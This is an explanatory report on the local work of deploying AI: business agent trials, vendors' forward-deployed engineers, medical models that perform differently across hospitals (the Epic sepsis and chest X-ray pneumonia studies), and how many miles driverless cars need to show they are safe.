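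During the trial, the agent proposes a decision on every invoice but doesn't issue payments. The clerks carry on as usual, and the engineers review the differences, some of which are the clerks' mistakes. Live work is harder than a demonstration. Andrew Jensen, the head of InitializeAI, a company that helps others deploy AI, told TechTarget that pilots often succeed because they have narrow tasks, curated data and close oversight. The trial also takes time, and one that runs from March to May won't include the year-end accounts.

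Before the agent pays its first bill, the heads of finance, security and audit have to agree on who is responsible for a wrong payment and how staff can stop the agent. Rebecca Wettemann of the analyst firm Valoir told TechTarget that many companies won't put AI into production until they feel comfortable with such arrangements. Once the agent is running, someone has to check a sample of payments and watch how many invoices it passes to a person. If that number jumps, the agent may be failing, or a large supplier may have redesigned its invoice.

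The table shows what the wholesaler would have to repeat after three kinds of change.

| Step | New AI model | New accounting system | New purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the job | no | no | seldom |
| Permissions | no | redo | adjust |
| Data connections | seldom | redo | seldom |
| Written rules | reword some | seldom | rewrite the affected ones |
| Test set | run again | convert and run again | add cases and run again |
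| Trial beside staff | short repeat | full repeat | short repeat |
| Sign-off | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| Monitoring | reset what counts as normal | reset what counts as normal | reset what counts as normal |

Switching to a new model takes the least work of these changes, as long as the test set exists. The engineers can run the new model through it overnight and spend their time on the cases where its answers differ. Without a test set, they would have to repeat most of the trial. Vendors replace their models so often that the test set may be the most valuable result of the first installation. A new accounting system requires repeating much of the original work, though agents can now write some of the connections themselves (a later section covers how well they do it).

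### What holds companies back

In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by TechTarget, nearly 90 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, but only about a third had begun to expand its use.

Singh and colleagues summarise the reasons reported in surveys from 2025 and 2026. The technical ones are old systems that are hard to connect to, sensitive data, and worries about reliability. Companies also report a shortage of skills, ownership split between departments, and disagreement between managers and staff about whether the organisation is ready.

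Such lists deserve some suspicion. The respondents are often executives, who may find it easier to blame old software than their own decisions, and some of the firms that run the surveys also sell the remedy. For example, McKinsey is an investor in the deployment business that OpenAI launched in May 2026.

AI use varied widely within TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster with about 1,000 employees, according to *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026). The study draws on interviews with 17 people between January and March 2026 and on the company's own survey from October 2025, in which 213 of 260 respondents used AI. In one editorial unit, 92 per cent of respondents used AI, and 64 per cent of those users found it highly valuable. In another, 59 per cent used it, and 20 per cent of those users found it highly valuable. Moe and colleagues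 attribute the gap to the kind of content each unit made and to differences in working culture.

One of TV 2's software teams wrote its own guidelines for using AI and agreed on several trials worth running, but carried out none of them. An enthusiast on the team used AI for everything, while a sceptic avoided it. After AI-generated code contributed to a fault in a live system, the sceptic began checking the enthusiast's work more closely, and others became reluctant to review code they suspected an AI had written. The enthusiast eventually stopped pushing for new projects.

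None of this involves a missing data connection, and an outside engineer could not easily have fixed it. The study covers only one company and mostly concerns staff using AI tools in their own work, not agents that run a process. But the gap between the two editorial units suggests that, for some kinds of AI, the site may be smaller than the company.

### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail

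Project NANDA at MIT reported in 2025 that about 95 per cent of generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. According to Costa, the finding is based on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments. People often shorten it to "95 per cent of pilots fail", which is a much stronger claim.

A pilot can work well and still be judged a failure because it produces no measurable profit. If the wholesaler's agent saved all 500 hours a month, at $30 an hour, it would save $180,000 a year. For a company with yearly costs of $200 million, that is 0.09 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in the price of timber. If the company kept the same clerks and gave them other work, it would see no saving at all.

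Pilots are also experiments, and a company that tries five ideas to keep one should expect to end four. The 95 per cent figure doesn't distinguish between trials that companies stopped for good reason, trials that stalled because they lacked a data connection, and trials that were still too new to show a return. The figure also comes from interviews and selected deployments, not a random sample of all pilots.

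Costa, who works for the technology services firm HCLTech, divides a project into six stages, from choosing a model to showing a financial result, with some projects dropping out at each. If 60 per cent survive each stage, about 5 per cent survive all six, which is consistent with the 95 per cent figure. If 80 per cent survive each stage, 26 per cent survive all six. Costa says the rates are illustrative, so the calculation isn't separate evidence for the 95 per cent.

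The NANDA researchers concluded that the few companies that got results differed from the rest in their approach rather than in the quality of their models, which fits the other evidence on company software. But their data describe the models and agents of 2025, and the figure shows only that few companies had found a clear profit by then.

### Vendors send their own engineers

AI companies responded in 2026 by doing more of the local work themselves. A forward-deployed engineer works for the vendor but builds the system inside the customer's organisation. The data-analysis company Palantir developed the role in the early to mid-2010s for government and intelligence agencies, which often could not say in advance exactly what they needed.

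Four companies committed about $9 billion to such programmes between early May and mid-July, by Forrester's count.

| Company | Programme | Money | Engineers or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Deployment Company | over $4 billion | about 150 at first, later "hundreds" |
| Microsoft | Frontier Company | $2.5 billion | 6,000 |
| Anthropic | Ode with Anthropic | $1.5 billion | – |
| AWS | forward-deployed engineering organisation | $1 billion | – |

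OpenAI controls its Deployment Company and shares ownership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators. The first 150 or so engineers and deployment specialists were to come from Tomoro, a consulting firm that OpenAI agreed to buy. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reported that in July the new company agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, bringing the total to hundreds. Anthropic's partners include the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.

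AWS gives the most specific timings, with 45 minutes to reach an idea, 45 hours to build a prototype and 45 days for a customer engagement. If three engineers worked on each engagement and went straight on to the next, 150 engineers could finish about 400 a year. At that rate, one engagement for each of the more than 2,000 businesses that OpenAI's partners sponsor would take about five years. A workforce of 6,000 could finish about 16,000 a year, if all of them were engineers. The team of three is a guess, and one engagement may cover only one or two of a company's workflows, but the calculation shows why all these companies are hiring. Job advertisements for forward-deployed engineers rose by more than 700 per cent in a year, according to an analysis that TechTarget cites. Cognizant, a large system integrator, aims to have 5,000 certified engineers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

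The way customers pay is changing too. Traditional consultants charged for their hours whether or not the system improved anything. Forrester reports that AWS measures its engagements by business results instead of billable hours, and argues that a vendor paid for results takes on the risk that the integration will fail. This should make these systems more affordable for smaller companies, because customers no longer pay for failed installations. However, the vendor presumably adds some of that cost to its price unless its engineers also fail less often.

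### Uber's sixteen teams

Uber did the same work with its own staff. Earlier in 2026, according to Forrester, it sent 30 of its engineers who were best at using AI to sit with its finance, legal and human resources departments. They watched how people worked for two weeks at a stretch because process diagrams and documentation don't show enough to automate the work, chief technology officer Praveen Neppalli Naga explained. Uber ran 16 of these teams, which it called agentic pods, over two months.

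| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Financial pacing reports | 2 days | 10 minutes |
| Dividing capital among 150 cities | 15 hours | 30 minutes |

Thirty engineers working full-time for two months provide about 260 engineer-weeks, or about 16 per pod. That is roughly a third of an engineer-year, far less than the two person-years of the Polish ERP projects, although an ERP system covers most of a company and a pod dealt with a few tasks.

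Whether the automation is worth 16 engineer-weeks depends on how often the task comes up. If two days means 16 hours of work and the report is weekly, automating it saves about 830 hours a year and makes up for the 640 hours of engineering in about nine months. If the report is monthly, that takes more than three years, even without upkeep. If the two days were mostly spent waiting for data, automation saves less labour, although managers may value getting the figures sooner.

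Uber is also an easier case than most. Its engineers already had access to the company's systems, understood the business and could go back to the same colleagues when something broke. An outside team has to negotiate access, learn the business and arrange continued contact with staff. The two tasks in the table are presumably among the sixteen pods' best results, and the published times exclude any hours staff spend checking the output.

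### Lasting work or a passing phase

Forrester thinks vendors' engineers are a temporary aid and that companies will eventually employ their own. Pivotal Labs, a software consultancy, worked this way more than a decade ago, staying with each client until the client could carry on alone. Jensen, by contrast, told TechTarget that the engineers may be a bridge "but the need they represent is permanent".

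These two views differ less than they seem to. If the wholesaler hires its own engineer instead of using OpenAI's, the work takes as many hours. Moving it in-house could make it somewhat faster, as at Uber, and would greatly affect the vendors' revenue. But how fast AI spreads depends on the total hours per site, which fall only if engineers can reuse what they built for the last customer.

There are signs that some of this work can be reused across companies. Anthropic is working with Fidelity Information Services (FIS), which supplies technology to banks, on an agent for money-laundering investigations, and FIS can spread the cost across its clients. The Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services has promised to contribute reusable components for Anthropic's Claude Code, starting with insurance claims and lending. Two banks' money-laundering investigations are probably much more alike than their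 businesses as a whole, so a vendor that divides the market by task may find groups of customers that one product can serve, like the zones used by hybrid corn breeders.

Experience with ERP suggests a limit to this. ERP packages had been standard products for decades when Wyrobek and Lula ran their survey, yet fitting them still cost several times as much as the licence. Some respondents named a cheaper Polish package, Comarch Optima, which cost less than PLN 25,000 per workstation with installation, about half the usual total. Smaller companies that chose cloud versions also reported good experiences, though the survey did not cover them.

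Computing centres in 1989 also varied widely in how much they relied on home-made software. According to Bresnahan and Greenstein, a third listed none among their most important programs, and half listed less than 10 per cent, while a minority depended on it heavily. Standard tools could not easily reduce the work for complex or unusual systems. The use of AI agents could divide in the same way. The many companies that resemble one another could buy standard products, while the large, unusual ones, which employ a lot of people, could have to pay for years of fitting.

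Vendors have mixed motives. A company that sells a model wants installation to be quick, since it earns money when customers use the model. A company that sells a platform also gains when its software becomes hard to remove, and Forrester warns that deep integration has this effect. The change in a vendor's hours from one customer to the next in the same industry would be a better guide than either side's forecasts. For now, AWS's 45 days is the closest thing to a baseline. If similar engagements still take that long in 2028, the engineers will have learned little that they could apply to new customers.

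## Why the same medical model performs differently in different hospitals

Vendors of business software seldom publish how well a product works for each customer. Medicine has better records because researchers have tested the same models at many hospitals and published the accuracy at each. Some models were much less accurate in a new hospital, though nobody had changed them.

The cause is distribution shift, the same mismatch between training data and real use that made a driving planner fail in Munich. A hospital's patients may be sicker than the ones a model learned from, and its scanners may come from another manufacturer. Its staff may code the same illness differently for billing, or its doctors may start treatment sooner. For this reason, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that good results in one outside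 test can't establish that a model works in the clinic that wants to use it.

### Disease rates and false alarms

The rate of disease affects a model's performance even if the model recognises the condition equally well everywhere. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80 per cent of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

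| | Hospital where 10% have the condition | Hospital where 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 14% |

Staff at the first hospital answer about two alarms for each real case, and staff at the second answer seven. In symbols, with sensitivity s, specificity c and disease rate p, the share of alarms that are true (the precision) is

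sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

A hospital can calculate this before installing anything if it knows its own disease rate and trusts the vendor's figures for sensitivity and specificity. But sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

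| Where the network trained | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at NIH | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

When the researchers pooled the test images from Mount Sinai and NIH, the network that had trained on both scored 0.931, far above its score at either hospital alone. This was because 34 per cent of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of NIH's, so a network could do well on the pooled set by working out which hospital an image came from. Ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from the two hospitals. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

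To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied the rate of pneumonia at each. When the rate was 5 per cent at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 at a third hospital, in Indiana. When it was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the pooled test but only 0.641 in Indiana, where the shortcut did not help.

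The same problem can arise inside one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish the two departments' images every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The researchers noticed the difference in machines only when they looked through the images.

Some of the gap in disease rates came from labelling. X-rays from Mount Sinai were labelled positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the other two sites. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are uncertain. Accuracy fell significantly in only three of the study's five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. Large losses are not the norm in medical imaging. *A practical guide to the implementation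 of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review in which most models did worse on outside data, but the drop was more than 0.10 in only about a quarter of the studies.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to about 41 per cent of the American inpatient market, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

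*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals had already installed. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model's AUC was 0.63. At an alarm threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent). Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors had already treated most of the sepsis patients it flagged, and it found just 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

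Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers called those codes imprecise but accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong given the definition it used. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis. The AUC of a newer Epic model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

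Treatment timing can also distort tests of a model's accuracy. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and the first Epic model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Its score could rise because the doctor had already noticed the problem, as University of Michigan researchers suspected (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024). Such a model looks most accurate in places where doctors act early and need it least.

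In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the model's accuracy at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it was lower at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. In the figures for each hospital that Patel and colleagues obtained, the correlation between sepsis rate and AUC is about −0.8, but it is only about −0.2 without the two hospitals where 12 per cent of patients had sepsis.

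A high disease rate therefore makes each alarm more likely to be true, by the arithmetic above, but the sicker patients who come with it can make the model worse at telling patients with the disease from those without it.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a large set of small decision trees in place of a single weighted sum, learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each customer retrain it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it first.

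| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate among the visits tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alarm catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

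The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUC varied about half as much between sites (by 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the old version on the same patients). It also stayed fairly accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered tests or antibiotics.

The remaining differences are large enough to matter in daily use. If Michigan had copied Emory's alarm score of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were true than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The figures in the last row depend on how quickly a hospital draws and tests blood. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so a slow hospital gets no usable warning for many of its early cases.

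Every site had retrained the model, so the study can't separate the effect of the local work from that of the better design. Some of Epic's other models did well without a redesign. For its deterioration index, which predicts emergency transfers to intensive care, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.79 across 15 sites, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. But its end-of-life model scored 0.76, against Epic's 0.89.

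Hospitals have been slow to switch. In May 2025, 78 organisations used the second version and 125 used the first, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second version, but more than 100 were still on the first, nearly three years after the second was released. At that rate, the rest would need about another year and a half. The need for local data may not be the main reason for the delay. Each organisation, rather than each hospital, retrains the model, so about eight hospitals share each round of work.

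### Do language models vary less between hospitals?

A language model that has read text from thousands of sources might depend less on the habits of one hospital. The older approach forces a choice between performing best at one hospital and performing well at many. *Generalizing machine learning models from clinical free text* (2025) reports on models trained on descriptions of medical procedures from 44 institutions. Models trained on data from a single institution did poorly elsewhere. Training on data from several institutions improved results at the others a great deal, but the resulting models never matched an institution's own model at that institution.

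*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for general models. The study tested three language models on admission notes for 9,923 patients at six Chinese psychiatric centres, using a one-sentence instruction and no local adjustment. GPT-4.0 performed best and matched the exact discharge diagnosis for 71.7 per cent of patients, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the centres. But all six centres recorded psychiatric examinations in a standard format, which removes one of the main sources of shift between hospitals.

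Three other studies measured how much accuracy models lose in a new setting. One compared models that assign diagnosis codes to patient records (*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, 2026). Another tuned a language model to list the other illnesses of sleep patients in Bern, then tested it on American notes (*Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, 2026). The third sorted questions that patients send to online hospitals (*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, 2026). The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses correct items or includes wrong ones.

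| Task | Model | First setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | BioMistral, a medical language model | 0.754 | 0.620 |
| Diagnosis codes | BiGRU, an older type of network | 0.501 | 0.184 |
| Other illnesses | Mistral-24B, tuned in Bern | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Patients' questions | HuatuoGPT-II, a medical language model, untuned | 0.595 | 0.390 |
| Patients' questions | Smaller classifier trained for the task | 0.680 | 0.582 |

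In the coding test, the language model lost 18 per cent of its score and the older network lost 63 per cent. But on patients' questions, the untuned language model lost about a third and the trained classifier lost only 14 per cent. General models therefore often vary less between hospitals, but not always. The best language models of late 2026 are much more capable than these and probably handle unfamiliar notes better.

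A model that reads clinical notes better would still face some of the same local problems. It can't change the rate of disease, and it can't determine which of three definitions of sepsis a hospital uses unless someone specifies one.

### What it takes to fit a model to a hospital

The easiest remedy is to keep the same model and change the score at which it alerts staff. To choose that score well, the hospital needs patients whose diagnosis it already knows. If 100 of them had the condition and the model caught 80, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 per cent. Halving that margin takes 400 cases. Where 2 per cent of patients have the condition, finding even 100 cases means going through the records of 5,000 patients.

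Recalibration changes the risk assigned to each score, so that about 20 per cent of patients given a 20 per cent risk turn out to have the condition. If only the disease rate differs between hospitals, a hospital can do this without labelling any cases. In the earlier example, an alarm at the first hospital meant odds of 80 to 90 that the patient had the condition. The odds before any alarm are 10 to 90 at that hospital and 2 to 98 at the second, so the second hospital's odds are 0.18 times the first's. Multiplying 80/90 by 0.18 gives odds of 0.16, or a 14 per cent chance, the same answer as in the table. When more than the disease rate differs, statisticians usually fit two correction factors to local data, and a common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without.

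A model that ranks patients in the wrong order needs fine-tuning, which means training it further on local data. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, had to match each of the sepsis model's inputs to its own records and then trained the model on about 250,000 visits from five months of 2023. At the sepsis rate Dutta and colleagues later measured, those visits would include about 7,000 cases. Nobody had to label them by hand, because a program can find sepsis by looking for cultures, antibiotics and failing organs in the records. The team reviewed 35 records and confirmed that its programs worked.

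X-rays have no such rule, so Zech and colleagues labelled 405 radiology reports by hand and used them to train a program that labelled the rest. Much less data can also be enough. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) cites a general deterioration model that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic.

In a silent trial, the model scores real patients but staff don't see the results. Mass General Brigham ran one for five and a half months in 2024. The trial showed that an alarm at a score of 9 would catch 82 per cent of sepsis cases, and that staff would have to check about nine patients for each true case. The scores are hidden because staff who see alarms may order more cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so they can make the model seem more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues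 acknowledge this risk in their study, where the hospitals already depended on sepsis alarms and could not turn them off for a trial.

These steps may have to be done separately for each department of a hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95 per cent of the clinical measurements studied were statistically linked to sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 38 per cent were in its intensive care unit. The machine learning models handled this difference better than simple scoring rules.

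### One outside test or a test at every hospital

Medical researchers have traditionally treated external validation, which means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where it was trained, as the final proof that the model works. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026) found external validation, including tests at several centres, in only 5.5 per cent of the records it reviewed.

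Youssef and colleagues want to replace it with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own past patients, runs it silently, tunes it if necessary, and repeats the tests for as long as it uses the model. They make three arguments in the preprint and in the version that *Nature Medicine* published, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023):

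- Researchers choose outside data sets for convenience, so passing a test on one says little about the next hospital or the next year.
- Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as when staff order a test. A model for predicting readmissions that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would be suspicious, since care in those places differs so much.
- Whether a model helps patients depends on what staff do with its output, which only a local test can measure.

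A hospital without its own data may not be able to rely on tests at a similar hospital. Nobody has a proven measure of how similar two populations are, and hospitals with the same kinds of patients may use different equipment and routines.

The weak point in their case is that a model can pass a local test by using a shortcut. A pneumonia model that learned to recognise Mount Sinai's ward scanners would do well in tests at Mount Sinai until the hospital bought new scanners. Zech and colleagues recommend testing at a varied set of hospitals partly because it exposes such shortcuts. Local tests detect different faults, so a vendor has good reason to test at varied hospitals before its customers test locally.

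Local validation may be impractical for small hospitals. It needs someone who can extract records, choose a definition and interpret the statistics, and a rural hospital may employ nobody with those skills. Even large organisations often skip the work. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Even with enough analysts, small hospitals have few cases to test on. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had a combined 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months, so each would need about 11 months on average to collect 100.

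Hospitals can avoid much of this by sharing the work, as small farms did by sharing reapers. Mass General Brigham trained one model for all nine of its hospitals, and it scored 0.89 at the two smallest, about the same as at its academic centres (0.88). That helps small hospitals in large systems, but an independent one would need its software vendor or a group of similar hospitals to do the testing. It would also have to decide how much evidence is enough, including how many trouble-free cases prove a model safe, which the next section covers.

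### What accreditors and regulators expect

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the use of AI. It asks hospitals to find out how a vendor tested a model and whether the vendor can tune or validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. It also asks them to keep monitoring the model after launch, with more effort where a mistake would do more harm. The guidance is voluntary, and the Joint Commission planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. Letting the effort vary with risk makes the guidance easier for small hospitals to follow, but leaves them to decide how much testing to do.

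The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before significantly changing an authorised device. This would make it impractical to retrain a model for every hospital. A manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's final guidance, from December 2024, allows the changes to differ between sites.

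Such a plan replaces a separate approval for each site with a one-time development cost. The hospital still has to supply test data, and the manufacturer still has to run the tests at each site. The plans apply only to products that the FDA reviews. Many prediction models reach hospitals as part of their record software without FDA review, so a hospital's own test may be the only independent check before the model affects patients.

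## How much safety evidence each new site needs

If a hospital uses a model on 300 patients without a harmful mistake, it can be fairly confident that such mistakes happen in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The same arithmetic gives the number of miles a driverless car must cover to show that it is as safe as a human driver. For fatal accidents, that number is so large that it matters greatly whether a company has to start counting again in each new city.

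### What a clean record proves

Suppose that harmful events happen at random, at a steady rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving M miles without one is e^(−λM). That chance falls to 5 per cent when λM equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After M miles without an event, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

λ < 3/M

The 95 per cent confidence means that a system with a rate of 3/M or higher would have a record this clean at most one time in 20. The chance that the system is safe also depends on how safe it seemed beforehand, so it need not be 95 per cent.

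Kalra and Paddock of RAND applied this rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless car would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing the rate of more common events takes far fewer miles. The crash rate in the table comes from EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) and includes unreported minor collisions.

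| Event | Rate for human drivers | Miles without an event needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million |
| Any crash | about 1 per 200,000 miles | 600,000 |

The 275 million miles are easier to reach now than they were in 2016. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it covers that distance in about 16 months.

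However, 275 million miles is a minimum. If one death occurs along the way, even through no fault of the car, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles, which is about 43 years of driving at Waymo's 2026 pace.

The physician Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* that Waymo's results after about 100 million miles resembled those of a drug trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) replied that confirming the trends would take far more driving. Slotkin's argument is stronger for injuries, which happen often enough to measure over that distance, while CleanTechnica's is stronger for deaths, which are rarer.

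Hospitals have the same difficulty with rare mistakes. To show that a model makes a fatal error in fewer than one case in 10,000, a hospital needs to test it on 30,000 patients without such an error. This is another reason for small hospitals to pool their tests.

### Tesla's miles in Houston

Tesla's Houston fleet had driven about 226,000 driverless miles by mid-October 2026, just before the company expanded its service area tenfold. If the cars had no crashes in those miles, the rule of three puts their crash rate below one per 75,000 miles. Human drivers crash about once per 200,000 miles, so even a crash-free record could not have shown that the cars matched them on minor collisions, let alone deaths.

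The perfect record is an assumption. In February 2026, when most of Tesla's robotaxis still carried a monitor, EVXL calculated that they crashed once every 57,000 miles, about 3.5 times as often as human drivers. At that rate the Houston fleet would have had about four crashes. Tesla describes its driverless record as much better, and in July it reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with no notable incidents in any city (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covered every crash, that mileage would show only that the crash rate was below one per 127,000 miles.

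For common crashes, this shortage of miles will not last. Tesla's driverless cars covered 558,000 miles across all cities in their best week, according to Lambert, so a week or two of driving is enough to test for minor collisions. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take nine and a half years. Tesla announced on 2 December that it had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving.

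Tesla relies mainly on a much larger body of evidence, the miles its customers drive using FSD (Supervised), software that drives while the owner watches and takes over if necessary. Customers had driven close to 10 billion miles with it by April 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026), and a dedicated test fleet adds more. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in January that safe driving without supervision would need about 10 billion miles, after earlier suggesting 6 billion (Electrek).

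Supervised miles are useful for finding rare situations, such as a mattress on a motorway, and training the software on them. But they are poor evidence of how often the car would crash unsupervised, because the owner prevents some of the crashes. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, compared with one per 660,000 for the average American driver. If owners prevent nine out of ten collisions, the software alone would have one every 530,000 miles, which is worse than the average driver. The software is at least as safe as the average driver only if owners prevent no more than about 88 per cent. Nobody outside Tesla knows the actual share, and critics also object that Tesla counts crashes differently from the government figures it uses for comparison.

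### How much old miles count in a new city

Waymo had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. If evidence from one city counted for nothing in another, each city would need its own 275 million miles, or 3.85 billion in all. That would take 19 years at Waymo's pace, and longer with each new city. If evidence carried over completely, 275 million miles would be enough for all of them.

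The truth must lie between these extremes, and a weight w between 0 and 1 can express it. A company that has driven 200 million miles elsewhere and wants to match the human death rate in a new city needs N new miles, where

N = 275 million − w × 200 million

This leaves 75 million new miles if w = 1, 175 million if w = 0.5, and the full 275 million if w = 0. All three figures assume that neither the old nor the new miles include a death.

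For common events the choice of w hardly matters. Showing that a system matches the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles, so 200 million old miles would be enough even at a weight of 2 per cent. The dispute over how far evidence carries over therefore matters mainly for deaths and other rare events.

One way to interpret w is to compare how often a single hazard came up in the old miles with how often it comes up in the new city. Suppose, with invented figures, that one mile in 100,000 in the old cities crossed a road at risk of flooding, and one mile in 10,000 does so in the new city. The 200 million old miles include as many such crossings as 20 million miles in the new city would, so w for flooding is 0.1. For a hazard that never occurred in the old cities, w is 0, however many miles the company has driven. For stopping at a red light, w is probably close to 1.

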